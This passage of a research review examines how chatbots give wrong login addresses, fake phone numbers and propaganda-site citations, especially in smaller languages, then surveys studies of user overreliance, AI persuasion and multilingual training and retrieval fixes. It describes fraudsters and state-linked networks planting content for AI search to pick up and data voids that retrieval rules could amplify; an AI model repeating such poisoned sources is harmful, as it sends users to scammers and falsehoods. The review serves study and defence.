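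In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four models, without web search, to list exactly 50 domains owned by each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. The results seem at first to confirm the pattern. Depending on the model, an average of 54% to 82% of the listed domains were genuine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes for some well-known brands but invented domains for Fastly, Roblox and TikTok.

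TikTok is well known, however. All three own relatively few domains, so a model that has to list 50 will run out of real ones. This problem doesn't arise when a user asks for one login page. The effect of failed searches is more relevant. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a search tool, the tool timed out for most brands, and the model filled its lists with plausible but invented domains. The share of genuine domains fell from 74% without the tool to 5% with it. A model could respond similarly when a search finds nothing about a small foreign bank, but Mashood and Nabeel didn't test this.

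None of these three studies breaks its results down by the brand's country or the language of the question. The link between language gaps and this kind of fraud is therefore an inference from the pattern for small brands, and the evidence for that pattern is one sentence without figures. The inference could be wrong, because a bank's web address is the same whatever language the customer speaks, and a model that has learned it in English might also give it when asked in Bengali. But the model has to connect a name in Bengali script with an address in Latin letters, and models often have trouble matching names across scripts.

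Fraudsters also care about the number of potential victims. In an invented example, chatbots get a million questions a year about a large bank and give a particular wrong address in 0.1% of their answers. They get 2,000 questions about a small bank and give a particular wrong address in 20%:

| | Questions a year | Same wrong address | People sent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
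| Small bank | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |

A customer of the small bank is 200 times as likely to get the wrong address, but a fraudster who can buy only one of the two wrong addresses would choose the one given for the large bank. Buying both costs little, so the small bank's customers are also at risk. A direct test would be to ask language models for the login pages of similar banks in, say, Kenya, Vietnam and the US, in English and in the local language, and to count every answer instead of counting each distinct address once.

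### Fake pages and phone numbers

A chatbot can also send users to an impostor when the real organisation is famous. When Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the login page of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, the top result was an imitation hosted on a free website builder. An industry expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* called this the most concerning finding because the page was already active. English text about Wells Fargo is plentiful, so a shortage of it cannot explain the error.

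*The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and the Chinese products Doubao and Kimi. The researchers searched for 100 known malicious websites, using each site's address, keywords from its pages and ordinary sentences. They rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% directly cited harmful content. Because the searches were built around malicious sites, these rates are much higher than users would normally see. Ordinary sentences produced less risky answers than searches for the address itself. In a separate case study, the researchers got search products to accept a phishing site as official.

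When models check an address that the user already has, they err mostly by rejecting real ones. Mashood and Nabeel also asked models whether a given domain belonged to a given brand. Without outside tools, the models wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the brands' real domains. They seldom accepted imitations, with rates from almost zero to about 4% in the three models for which the paper gives this result. Looking up who had registered the domain cut the wrong rejections to between 20% and 33%. A wrong rejection inconveniences the customer but doesn't expose their password.

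Phone numbers are harder to check because they contain no brand name. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that models rarely decline to give one. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a number in 99% of cases and ChatGPT in 97%. The 36% in the title is not a fraud rate, since most wrong numbers presumably lead nowhere or to a stranger.

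Fraudsters also plant fake phone numbers online for chatbots to find. The security company Aurascape asked Perplexity for the official reservations number of the airline Emirates and got one that led to a scam call centre, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*. Scammers had spread such numbers on hacked websites, YouTube and the review site Yelp. Gizmodo could not get a chatbot to give a fake number in some quick tests, so the problem may be intermittent, or the AI companies may have fixed the cases Aurascape reported.

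The Indian delivery company Swiggy has no customer helpline, and its website warns that any number claiming to be one is fake. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Google's AI Mode still listed several "customer service contact options". One was a line for Swiggy's business partners, and two appeared in no official directory. Swiggy had published the correct information, so the error was not due to a source gap. Models made a similar error in the PopMCQ test, where they mostly chose a wrong name when the right answer was "None of the above".

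### Who has lost money

In a few known cases, people followed a chatbot's answer to an impostor and were harmed. According to the OECD incident entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), people reported losing money after calling numbers in Google's AI summaries. Luo and colleagues cite a software developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT that sent his private key to a fake site for the cryptocurrency network Solana. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a supposed Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer.

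There appears to be no documented case of someone outside the English-speaking world being scammed after a chatbot sent them to an impostor. The Swiggy case comes close, because one of the numbers AI Mode gave also appears in a misled customer's complaint, but the customer may have found it elsewhere. Unit 42 found two fake betting sites in Bengali, with prices in Bangladeshi taka. These show that criminals target people in Bangladesh with addresses that a model can predict, but not how visitors reached the sites.

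Warnings from other countries do not fill this gap. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT (2025), relayed Netcraft's results, and a Japanese notice about fake support numbers, the University of Yamanashi's *生成AIを悪用した偽サポート電話番号に注意!* (2026), describes the method as one found abroad.

The lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are none. A police report may record the number a victim called but not where the victim found it. The fraud is also older than chatbots, which makes their contribution hard to isolate. Free Press Journal's *Fake customer care call costs woman 2.96 lakh in Indore* describes an Indian woman who searched Google for Amazon's helpline, called a fake number and lost 296,239 rupees. The article mentions no chatbot. To show that chatbots add to the harm, a study would have to compare how often chatbots and ordinary search engines lead people to such numbers.

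### Imitation news outlets

Some impostors copy a real newspaper, while others invent one that looks independent. To recognize an invented outlet as fake, a chatbot needs information about the country's press or the site's owner. Lin and Blachez report that in NewsGuard's audit, Copilot cited an AmigoNews.net article that repeated the false story about the Taiwanese petition. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, attributed the 13-site network that includes AmigoNews to employees of Chinese state media.

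Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* names the state broadcaster CGTN as the network's operator. The American company Graphika had found 11 of the sites in August 2025. The sites published AI-written summaries and translations of CGTN's reports in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, and their posting times matched CGTN's to the minute. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* also reports shared advertising and tracking codes. The sites have names such as Viet World Now and Namaste Headlines, which suggest independent outlets for Vietnamese and Indian readers.

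A reader who saw only one of these sites would have had little reason to suspect CGTN's involvement, and a single article retrieved by a chatbot would have given little sign of it. Graphika published its findings, including the AmigoNews address, before the article that Copilot cited appeared in December 2025. The information needed to reject the site was therefore public, but Copilot either did not find it or did not use it.

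An impostor can reach speakers of a language without writing in it. AmigoNews publishes in English, but Copilot's answer appears to have been in Mandarin. When ISD tested chatbots on the war in Ukraine, the Russian sources they cited in response to Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English.

Citizen Lab's *Paperwall* (2024) reports that in November 2023, South Korea's National Cyber Security Center exposed 18 Korean-language sites that posed as local news outlets, and attributed them to a Chinese public relations firm. The Pravda network began with local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, according to VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024). Around 40 of its sites are in Russian and have names like those of local papers in Kyiv, Kherson or Donetsk, according to the NewsGuard audit in the AI Incident Database.

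Such reports establish that the sites exist, but they don't show whether chatbots use them. There seem to be no published tests of whether chatbots cite the Korean sites or the Vietnamese ones in the CGTN network. For Latvian, Re:Baltica ran an experiment with five chatbots. When the journalists asked in Latvian how the Baltic states treat local Russians, Claude listed two articles from the Pravda network and Grok listed one. ChatGPT used an article from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights group in the Demos study. The answers did not directly repeat propaganda, but a reader who followed ChatGPT's link would have found what looked like a human rights organisation reporting "large-scale political repression" of Russian speakers.

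In 2025, Nordic fact-checkers tested Copilot on a false story that a Danish F-16 pilot had been killed when a flight school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih was attacked. They put the question in Danish. Defence24's *Have Russian disinformation methods in the Nordic region changed?* reports that Copilot said yes and gave the Danish Pravda site as its only source. ChatGPT's answer was more balanced and pointed to conflicting reports. Copilot's answer is the clearest known case of an imitation outlet supplying a false answer in a smaller language, although it is a single answer that the fact-checkers chose as a striking example.

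## Studies of how users trust and check answers in different languages

A false answer about a bank or a Danish pilot does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. Researchers have run large experiments on how readily people rely on chatbots, but mostly in English. The main experiment that compares languages covers only those with plenty of published text. For most of the world's languages, the evidence on whether people believe or act on a chatbot's answers is indirect.

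### Confident wording in different languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied how a model's wording affects trust. The researchers prompted three models from 2024 to answer 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and to express how sure they were. They sorted the wording into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure"). GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in the other languages.

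For the second half of the study, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, half in English and half in the other language. With each question came the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and the participant chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Rathi and colleagues combined the two halves as follows:

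estimated risk = share of strongly worded replies that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o wrong when it uses strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B wrong when it uses strong wording | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
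| Estimated risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

No participant relied on a wrong answer, because the replies broke off before the answer. The two factors also come from different sets of questions. If people are warier of answers to the questions a model tends to get wrong, the true risk is lower than the table shows.

The English column averages all three groups, so the first row partly compares different people. The French speakers relied on strong wording about as much in French as in English, so most of the 12-point gap in the table is probably due to these participants being more cautious. The Japanese result is more convincing because the same people relied more on expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese than in English.

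For GPT-4o, the estimated risk is 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. Users' greater reliance on the model multiplies the risk by 1.19, and the model's higher error rate multiplies it by 1.32, so the error rate accounts for more of the difference.

GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. This hedging gave Japanese speakers less protection than one might expect, because people hedge so routinely in Japanese that participants tended to ignore it. Models also rarely express their confidence unless prompted, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain replies even more than on strongly worded ones.

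### When users don't find out that an answer was wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that misleads them. In one experiment, 420 undergraduates answered reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them from GPT-4.5. The assistant was either always right or always wrong on the first four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was, on average, 95% sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. Among students who could converse with the assistant, these shares switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

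| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's past accuracy made no significant difference when students received no feedback. When they did receive it, they became better at resisting an assistant that had misled them, but most accepted a wrong answer from one that had been reliable.

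Uneven knowledge could make this problem worse. A user can often confirm that a chatbot is right about famous people and major events. The user may then trust it about a village election or a small bank, where it is less reliable and its mistakes are harder to discover. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the subject changes in this way.

Students who felt sure of their own answers were somewhat protected against false arguments. At the start of the first two experiments, when the assistant disputed such an answer, it persuaded 84% of students when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. When students were unsure, false arguments worked as well as true ones. Without feedback, about 90% of unsure students switched to the assistant's answer, compared with the roughly 40% implied by the researchers' estimate of chance switching.

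Most chatbot users would probably be harder to persuade than these students, because the researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and the students were not allowed to look anything up. In the experiment with 420 students, a conversation persuaded 42%, while a one-line hint without an argument persuaded only 17%. But the ban on outside sources did put the students in a similar position to someone who can't find a reliable page in their language.

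The students also found it hard to tell mistakes from deception. After an assistant instructed to mislead them had given four wrong answers, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A user who notices a false answer may therefore not suspect that someone planted it.

### Persuasion with true and false claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models set up to change their minds. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

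Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than only telling it to be persuasive, raised the average shift in opinion from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. It also made some models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of including so many facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, explained in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot starts making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence. A model would presumably run out sooner when arguing about a country it has little information on, but Hackenburg and colleagues' study can't test that,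 because all the issues were relevant to British politics and the participants were fluent in English.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around elections in three countries and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives these results:

| Country | Participants | Effect on candidate preference | Effect when the chatbot could not cite facts |
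|---|---|---|---|
| US | Over 2,300 | Up to 3.9 points | Not reported |
| Canada | Over 1,500 | Nearly three times the US effect | Fell by more than half |
| Poland | Over 2,100 | About three times the US effect | Fell by 78% |

The US figure is for likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often than those supporting centrist ones.

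The larger effect in Poland doesn't show that people are easier to persuade in Polish, because the candidates and voters also differed and Canada had a similar effect. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", referring to the difference in accuracy between the political sides. The same reasoning might apply to differences between languages, but the experiments didn't vary the models' knowledge of each country.

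In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India learned about a policy, an investment or a food supplement from either Gemini 3 Pro or static cards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but not always in the same direction. On health and public policy, they were more willing to sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up part of their bonus, yet their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

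These comparisons show how often each outcome occurred in each country, not how much more effective the chatbot was there than the cards. The policies also differed by country. The results are a good reason not to assume that British and American findings apply in India, but they don't show whether Indians are easier to manipulate or whether language plays a part.

Persuasion in everyday use may be much weaker than in these experiments. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 American voters used a chatbot the researchers had built. With one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Support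 for a specific proposal shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations was small partly because 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If their views did not change, the effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small. This result is somewhat reassuring about the favourable tone that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese answers about China. It is less reassuring about false facts, because a person who asks where to vote has already raised the subject and wants an answer to act on. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found in experiments on political behaviour that persuasion can also affect what people do.

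### Looking for facts in another language

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without verifying it. This is a share of people, so it doesn't measure what share of answers goes unchecked or whether people check less in some languages.

The WikiGap user study gives some evidence on whether people can use sources in other languages. Wang and colleagues had 21 regular readers of English Wikipedia answer questions about dishes such as injera and paella. Each reader took two quizzes. In one, WikiGap displayed translated facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions beside the English article. In the other, readers had to open those editions themselves and could use the browser's translation function.

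Participants answered 91% of the questions correctly in an average of 12 minutes with WikiGap, compared with 73% in 21 minutes without it. The comparison favours WikiGap because the researchers built the quizzes from facts that the tool displayed. The 73% score suggests that people can find many facts in foreign-language articles with ordinary machine translation. But the researchers told participants which articles to use, so the result doesn't show that readers would look there on their own.

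Several participants had assumed that all editions contained the same information, and a reader who believes that has no reason to open another one. One participant said they would trust a fact more if it came from the language of the dish's home country. That is often sensible, but an impostor could exploit it by publishing in the local language. The study also examined the reverse of the problem facing a Bengali speaker, who may need facts that exist only in English.

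Some people already use English sources in this way. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that a fifth of English Wikipedia's visitors were in India. In a 2011 survey, 93% of Wikipedia editors said they read the English edition, though English was a primary language for only 52%. People who don't read English depend more on translation, and they first have to know that a relevant page exists.

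Teaching people to check answers themselves is difficult. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot with about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore. The chatbot guided users through checking real photographs with false captions. Users immediately became slightly better at telling true from false (by about 0.1 standard deviations), but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when they no longer had the chatbot. The experiment varied the form of the correction but not its language.

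### How much a shortage of sources could matter

A shortage of reliable sources harms users at this step only if they try to check. In simplified form:

share still deceived = 1 − (share who check × share of checks that reveal the error)

Suppose a third of users check a false answer, and checking reveals the error 90% of the time in English but only 30% of the time in Bengali. Then 70% of the English speakers and 90% of the Bengali speakers remain deceived. Even if every check succeeded in English and every check failed in Bengali, the shares would be 67% and 100%. When only a third of users check, a gap in available sources can therefore increase the share of deceived users by at most half through its effect on checking, although the gap may also make the model more likely to give the false answer.

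The formula leaves out checks that make users more convinced of a false answer, which could happen in a data void. Someone who followed Copilot's only source for the Danish pilot story, for example, would have found the same story on a Pravda site and might have taken it as confirmation.

No published experiment appears to compare how persuasive false answers are in well-covered and poorly covered languages. A test could give bilingual people the same false answers in English and, say, Swahili, let them search the web, and record what they checked and what they did next. Giving half of the participants a reliable Swahili page would separate the effect of missing sources from the effect of the language itself. The test would also need people who read only Swahili, because bilingual participants could make up for missing Swahili sources by searching in English.

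## Training and retrieval methods for closing the gap

The right remedy depends on the kind of gap. Training a model to answer consistently could close an access gap, such as the one over Rashed Al Shashai's nationality, but it adds no new facts. Closing a coverage gap requires more text, either in training or through a search. A source gap remains until someone publishes reliable information.

Most studies of these remedies measured accuracy or consistency, and few included planted falsehoods. There is therefore little direct evidence of how well the remedies would work against someone trying to deceive users.

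### Training for consistent answers

*PolyFact*, from June 2026, compares several ways of training a model to give the same answers across languages. The researchers turned 58,807 facts from Wikidata into four-option multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Nine of the languages have plenty of text, and the other three are Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. They trained two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: OLMo 2, which had learned mainly from English text, and the multilingual Qwen 2.5. Before this training, OLMo chose the right option in all 12 languages for 1.7% of the test facts, and Qwen did so for 5.3%.

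Four of the methods train on the questions themselves, and the fifth trains on ordinary text:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model each question with its right answer, one language at a time.
- Direct consistency optimisation pushes the model to give the candidate answers similar probabilities in every language.
- CM-Align uses the model's own behaviour in English as the example for the other languages.
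- Reinforcement learning with pooled rewards has the model answer each question eight times in all 12 languages, scores the answers together, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.
- Continued pretraining has the model predict more text, here translated TED talks, before it trains on any questions.

The reward for one round of 12 answers in the fourth method is:

reward = points for the 12 answers + 1 if all 12 are right

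A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0, and an answer that isn't among the options loses half a point. A model with eight right answers, three wrong options and one answer outside the options would score 7.5.

Training then depends on differences between the scores for the same fact. If the model is right every time, or chooses a wrong option every time, there is no difference to learn from. The method therefore suits an access gap, where the model already has the fact in some languages, better than a coverage gap. (With only four options, lucky guesses earn points too, so some of the training may go into facts the model never knew.)

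The researchers also tested the models on questions without options, where the model had to write the answer itself. Seven of the languages in that test had been part of the training and ten had not. The rows marked "before" give percentages, and the others give changes in percentage points:

| Model and method | Multiple choice, nine larger languages | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 | Written answers, trained languages | Written answers, other languages |
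|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Consistency optimisation | +0.9 | +4.7 | +2.6 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +0.1 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen, before | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
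| Consistency optimisation | +5.2 | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy the most, but little of the gain carried over to written answers, which are closer to what a chatbot's users see. The models seem to have learned the multiple-choice format more than how to use their knowledge in other languages. The gains that carried over best came from reinforcement learning for Qwen and from CM-Align for OLMo, whose strong English was a good example to copy.

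Consistency optimisation produced the most consistent answers, but some were consistently wrong. The share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages rose by 4.7 points, while the share it got consistently wrong rose by 2.6, or about one new shared error for every two new shared successes. In Qwen, the ratio was one to five. The researchers warn that improving recall across languages may also spread false or biased facts. If a model has learned a falsehood from state media in one language, this kind of training could carry it into others, though nobody has tested this with planted falsehoods.

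Reinforcement learning improved OLMo's weaker languages proportionally more than English, but not always by more percentage points. The share of correct written answers rose from 7.9% to 20.7% in Arabic and from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese. English, which started at 62.9%, rose by about 11 points, so its lead over Chinese grew by about 5 points, although the researchers conclude that the method narrows the spread between strong and weak languages. The rise in English also suggests that part of the improvement came from something other than transferring facts between languages, perhaps from OLMo getting better at giving short answers.

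In one Spanish example, the original OLMo had "London" among its most likely words in the later layers but did not produce "Londres". After reinforcement learning, the Spanish name became more likely than the English one. The number of neurons active mainly for English also rose by 38%, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by about a third. This may mean that the model now relies more on English internally, which would make errors in English text matter more in every language. The researchers didn't test this by switching these neurons off.

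Continued pretraining did the most harm. On its own, it lowered the accuracy of written answers in the trained languages by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning, consistency optimisation and reinforcement learning also produced written answers that were worse by as much as 17 points when they followed continued pretraining. OLMo's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so the researchers think the extra text disrupted how the models write answers and did not erase their factual knowledge. The text was a small amount by pretraining standards and consisted of short passages that mixed several languages. The result is a good reason not to train on such passages as a quick fix, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding billions of words of ordinary Bengali.

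Even in the best result, Qwen gave the right answer in all 12 languages for fewer than 12% of the facts. Both models are small, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Prompts and steering

Some methods leave the model's parameters alone. The simplest adds the English name of an entity to a question in another language, which, as described earlier, raised OLMo's accuracy by 13 points and Gemma's by 3. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the original name with the English one. Consistency here is again the share of facts right in both of two languages, out of those right in at least one:

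| Model | Original question | English name replaces the original | English name added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 27% | 24% | 28% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 39% | 52% | 55% |

Adding the name worked better than replacing it in all 12 models. Larger multilingual models gained less than small ones, probably because they already recognise most names. The larger OLMo models, however, gained more than the smallest.

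Liu and colleagues took the correct English names from their dataset. A chatbot would have to find the right name itself, which is easy for France but hard for an artist whose name has at least four English spellings. If the chatbot picked the name of a different person or bank, the prompt would cause the substitution it was meant to prevent.

In July 2026, Manev tried to make a model answer English questions as it would if someone had asked them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. This could help the collector in London who asks about Al Shashai in English, if the model has the fact in Arabic. Manev tested three main methods on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters:

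- A persona prompt tells the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the group that speaks the other language.
- Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it works on the answer.
- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, which Manev trained to prefer the other language's answers.

The table shows the distance between the model's answers in English and its answers in the other language, on questions where the two had differed. A distance of 0 would mean the same mix of answers in both languages.

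| Language | No change | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The improvements were statistically significant for Bulgarian and German but not for Spanish. Steering also damaged answers that needed no correction. In one Bulgarian setting, it made the results worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36. The persona prompt and the adapter changed such answers very little.

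The persona prompt had a much broader effect on questions about everyday life. When choosing between an option typical of the other country and one typical of the English-speaking world, the model picked the other country's option in 33% of cases without the prompt and 86% with it. That is useful for questions about local customs, but the prompt might bring in the political slant of a country's press along with its facts. Manev didn't test political questions, and mainly measured whether answers moved towards those given in the other language, not whether they were true.

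### Adding training text

Closing a gap in a model's own knowledge requires training it on new text. Takase and Honda found that scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training in Japanese, and models built for one European language depended less on English, though a larger multilingual model still outperformed them. Many languages don't have enough text for this, so developers have tried to produce more by machine translation.

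In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fairly small translation model to translate a large collection of educational English web pages into nine languages, sentence by sentence. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the translated pages. It scored 44.4% in Swahili, compared with 40.2% for a Gemma model twice its size. In Welsh it scored 38.7%, compared with 37.1% for a larger model built for Welsh and English.

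These are good results for a small model, but the tests covered school science, common sense and reading, with hardly any local facts. Swahili translations of English pages can help a model handle Swahili, and perhaps use facts it learned in English, but they can't teach it facts that the English pages lack, such as details about a Kenyan savings cooperative.

Translation quality varies enormously between languages. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained small models on English text translated into Indonesian and Tamil. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, where 100 is a perfect match, their translation software scored 38.7 for Indonesian and only 4.6 for Tamil. They tested whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, a choice that guessing gets right half the time. These are the results for the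 largest version:

| Training text | Indonesian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translated text only | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Translated text, then some original text | 54.5% | 72.8% |

The Indonesian model did no better than chance after training on translated text alone. Further training on original text improved both the Indonesian and Tamil models, and the Tamil model slightly outperformed one trained only on original text, despite being trained on half as much original text. Translation therefore seems to work best as a first stage. Velasco and Roque also found that recognising abusive language in Indonesian, which depends on local usage, required more original text.

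Neither study measured the effect of poor translation on factual accuracy. Llama-3-70B's mistake about Dijon began with a misread name, and a model could learn that kind of mistake if translation software got a name wrong on thousands of training pages. Shen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from FactNet, their collection of Wikipedia passages matched to facts. Fact-checking models trained on its original passages beat models that relied on machine translation by 7.5 and 7.3 points on two multilingual tests. The advantage was largest in languages where translation was poor. Shen and colleagues had reason to hope for this result because they built the collection, but it fits the other results.

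Adding text can also make manipulation easier, because fewer pages contradict a falsehood once it is translated into a small language. Any large publisher is also a major source in a small language, so developers looking for more Irish text, for example, may collect the Pravda network's Irish pages.

### How a search across languages works

Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned. A typical system that covers several languages works in four steps:

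1. Before anyone asks a question, software converts each passage in the collection into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings should get similar numbers, whatever language they are in.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and selects the passages with the closest numbers.
3. A second program compares each of these passages with the question more carefully and keeps the best few.
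4. The language model reads the remaining passages and writes an answer in the user's language.

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) measured where this process fails for Arabic and English. They used 390 laws of the United Arab Emirates and its foreign ministry's travel advice, all available in both languages. For each document, they kept one of the two versions at random and generated questions in a randomly chosen language. As a result, neither language had more or better text, and each answer existed in only one language.

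The system selected 20 passages in the second step and kept five in the third. A right answer generally requires all the steps to succeed:

right answers ≈ share found × share of those kept × share of those answered correctly

With the better of two conversion models, this gives 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.79 for the laws, or about 58%, close to the system's actual 60%. Without documents, the language model answered 27% correctly.

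The averages hide a large difference between languages. These are the results for the laws with both conversion models, BGE-M3 and M-E5:

| Question | Document | Found with BGE-M3 | Right answer | Found with M-E5 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

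The worst case is an English question whose answer exists only in Arabic. The London collector faces this problem if the best pages on Al Shashai are in Arabic. Arabic speakers who need an English document get good results with one conversion model and poor results with the other.

To find the cause, Amiraz and colleagues limited the search to the language that contained the answer, and the differences almost disappeared. The software could match an English question with an Arabic passage, but when it ranked Arabic and English passages in a single list, it often put those in the language of the question first.

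They then reserved ten of the 20 places for each language. This raised the share of questions for which the system found the right passage by 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and by about 20 with M-E5, and did little harm when the question and document were in the same language. It is a simple remedy for two languages with equal amounts of text. With 12 languages, each would get fewer than two places. Amiraz and colleagues also say that unequal collections remain an open problem.

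Retrieval can make a model less accurate when the search fails to find the answer. When none of the 20 passages contained the answer, the language model was right only about 10% of the time, compared with 27% without documents. Some of those questions may have been harder than average, and the researchers had told the model to use only the passages. But the result suggests that irrelevant pages can keep a model from using facts it already has.

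Reserving places would also help an attacker exploit a data void. If the only Irish pages about laboratories in Armenia belong to the Pravda network, a rule that always includes Irish pages guarantees those pages a place. Without the rule, accurate English pages might push them out.

Finding the right page doesn't guarantee a right answer. *MLAIRE* reports that models answered non-English questions much less accurately from an English passage than from an equivalent passage in the user's language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models were also better at citing the right document when it was in the language of the question, which matters for users who want to check an answer.

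### How much there is to find

Retrieval can find a fact only if someone has written it down. FactNet gives an idea of how often Wikipedia pages leave facts out. Shen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata whose subject had a Wikipedia page in a given language and looked for a passage on that page that stated the fact. They found one for 79% of the facts in languages with plenty of text, but for only 36% in languages with little.

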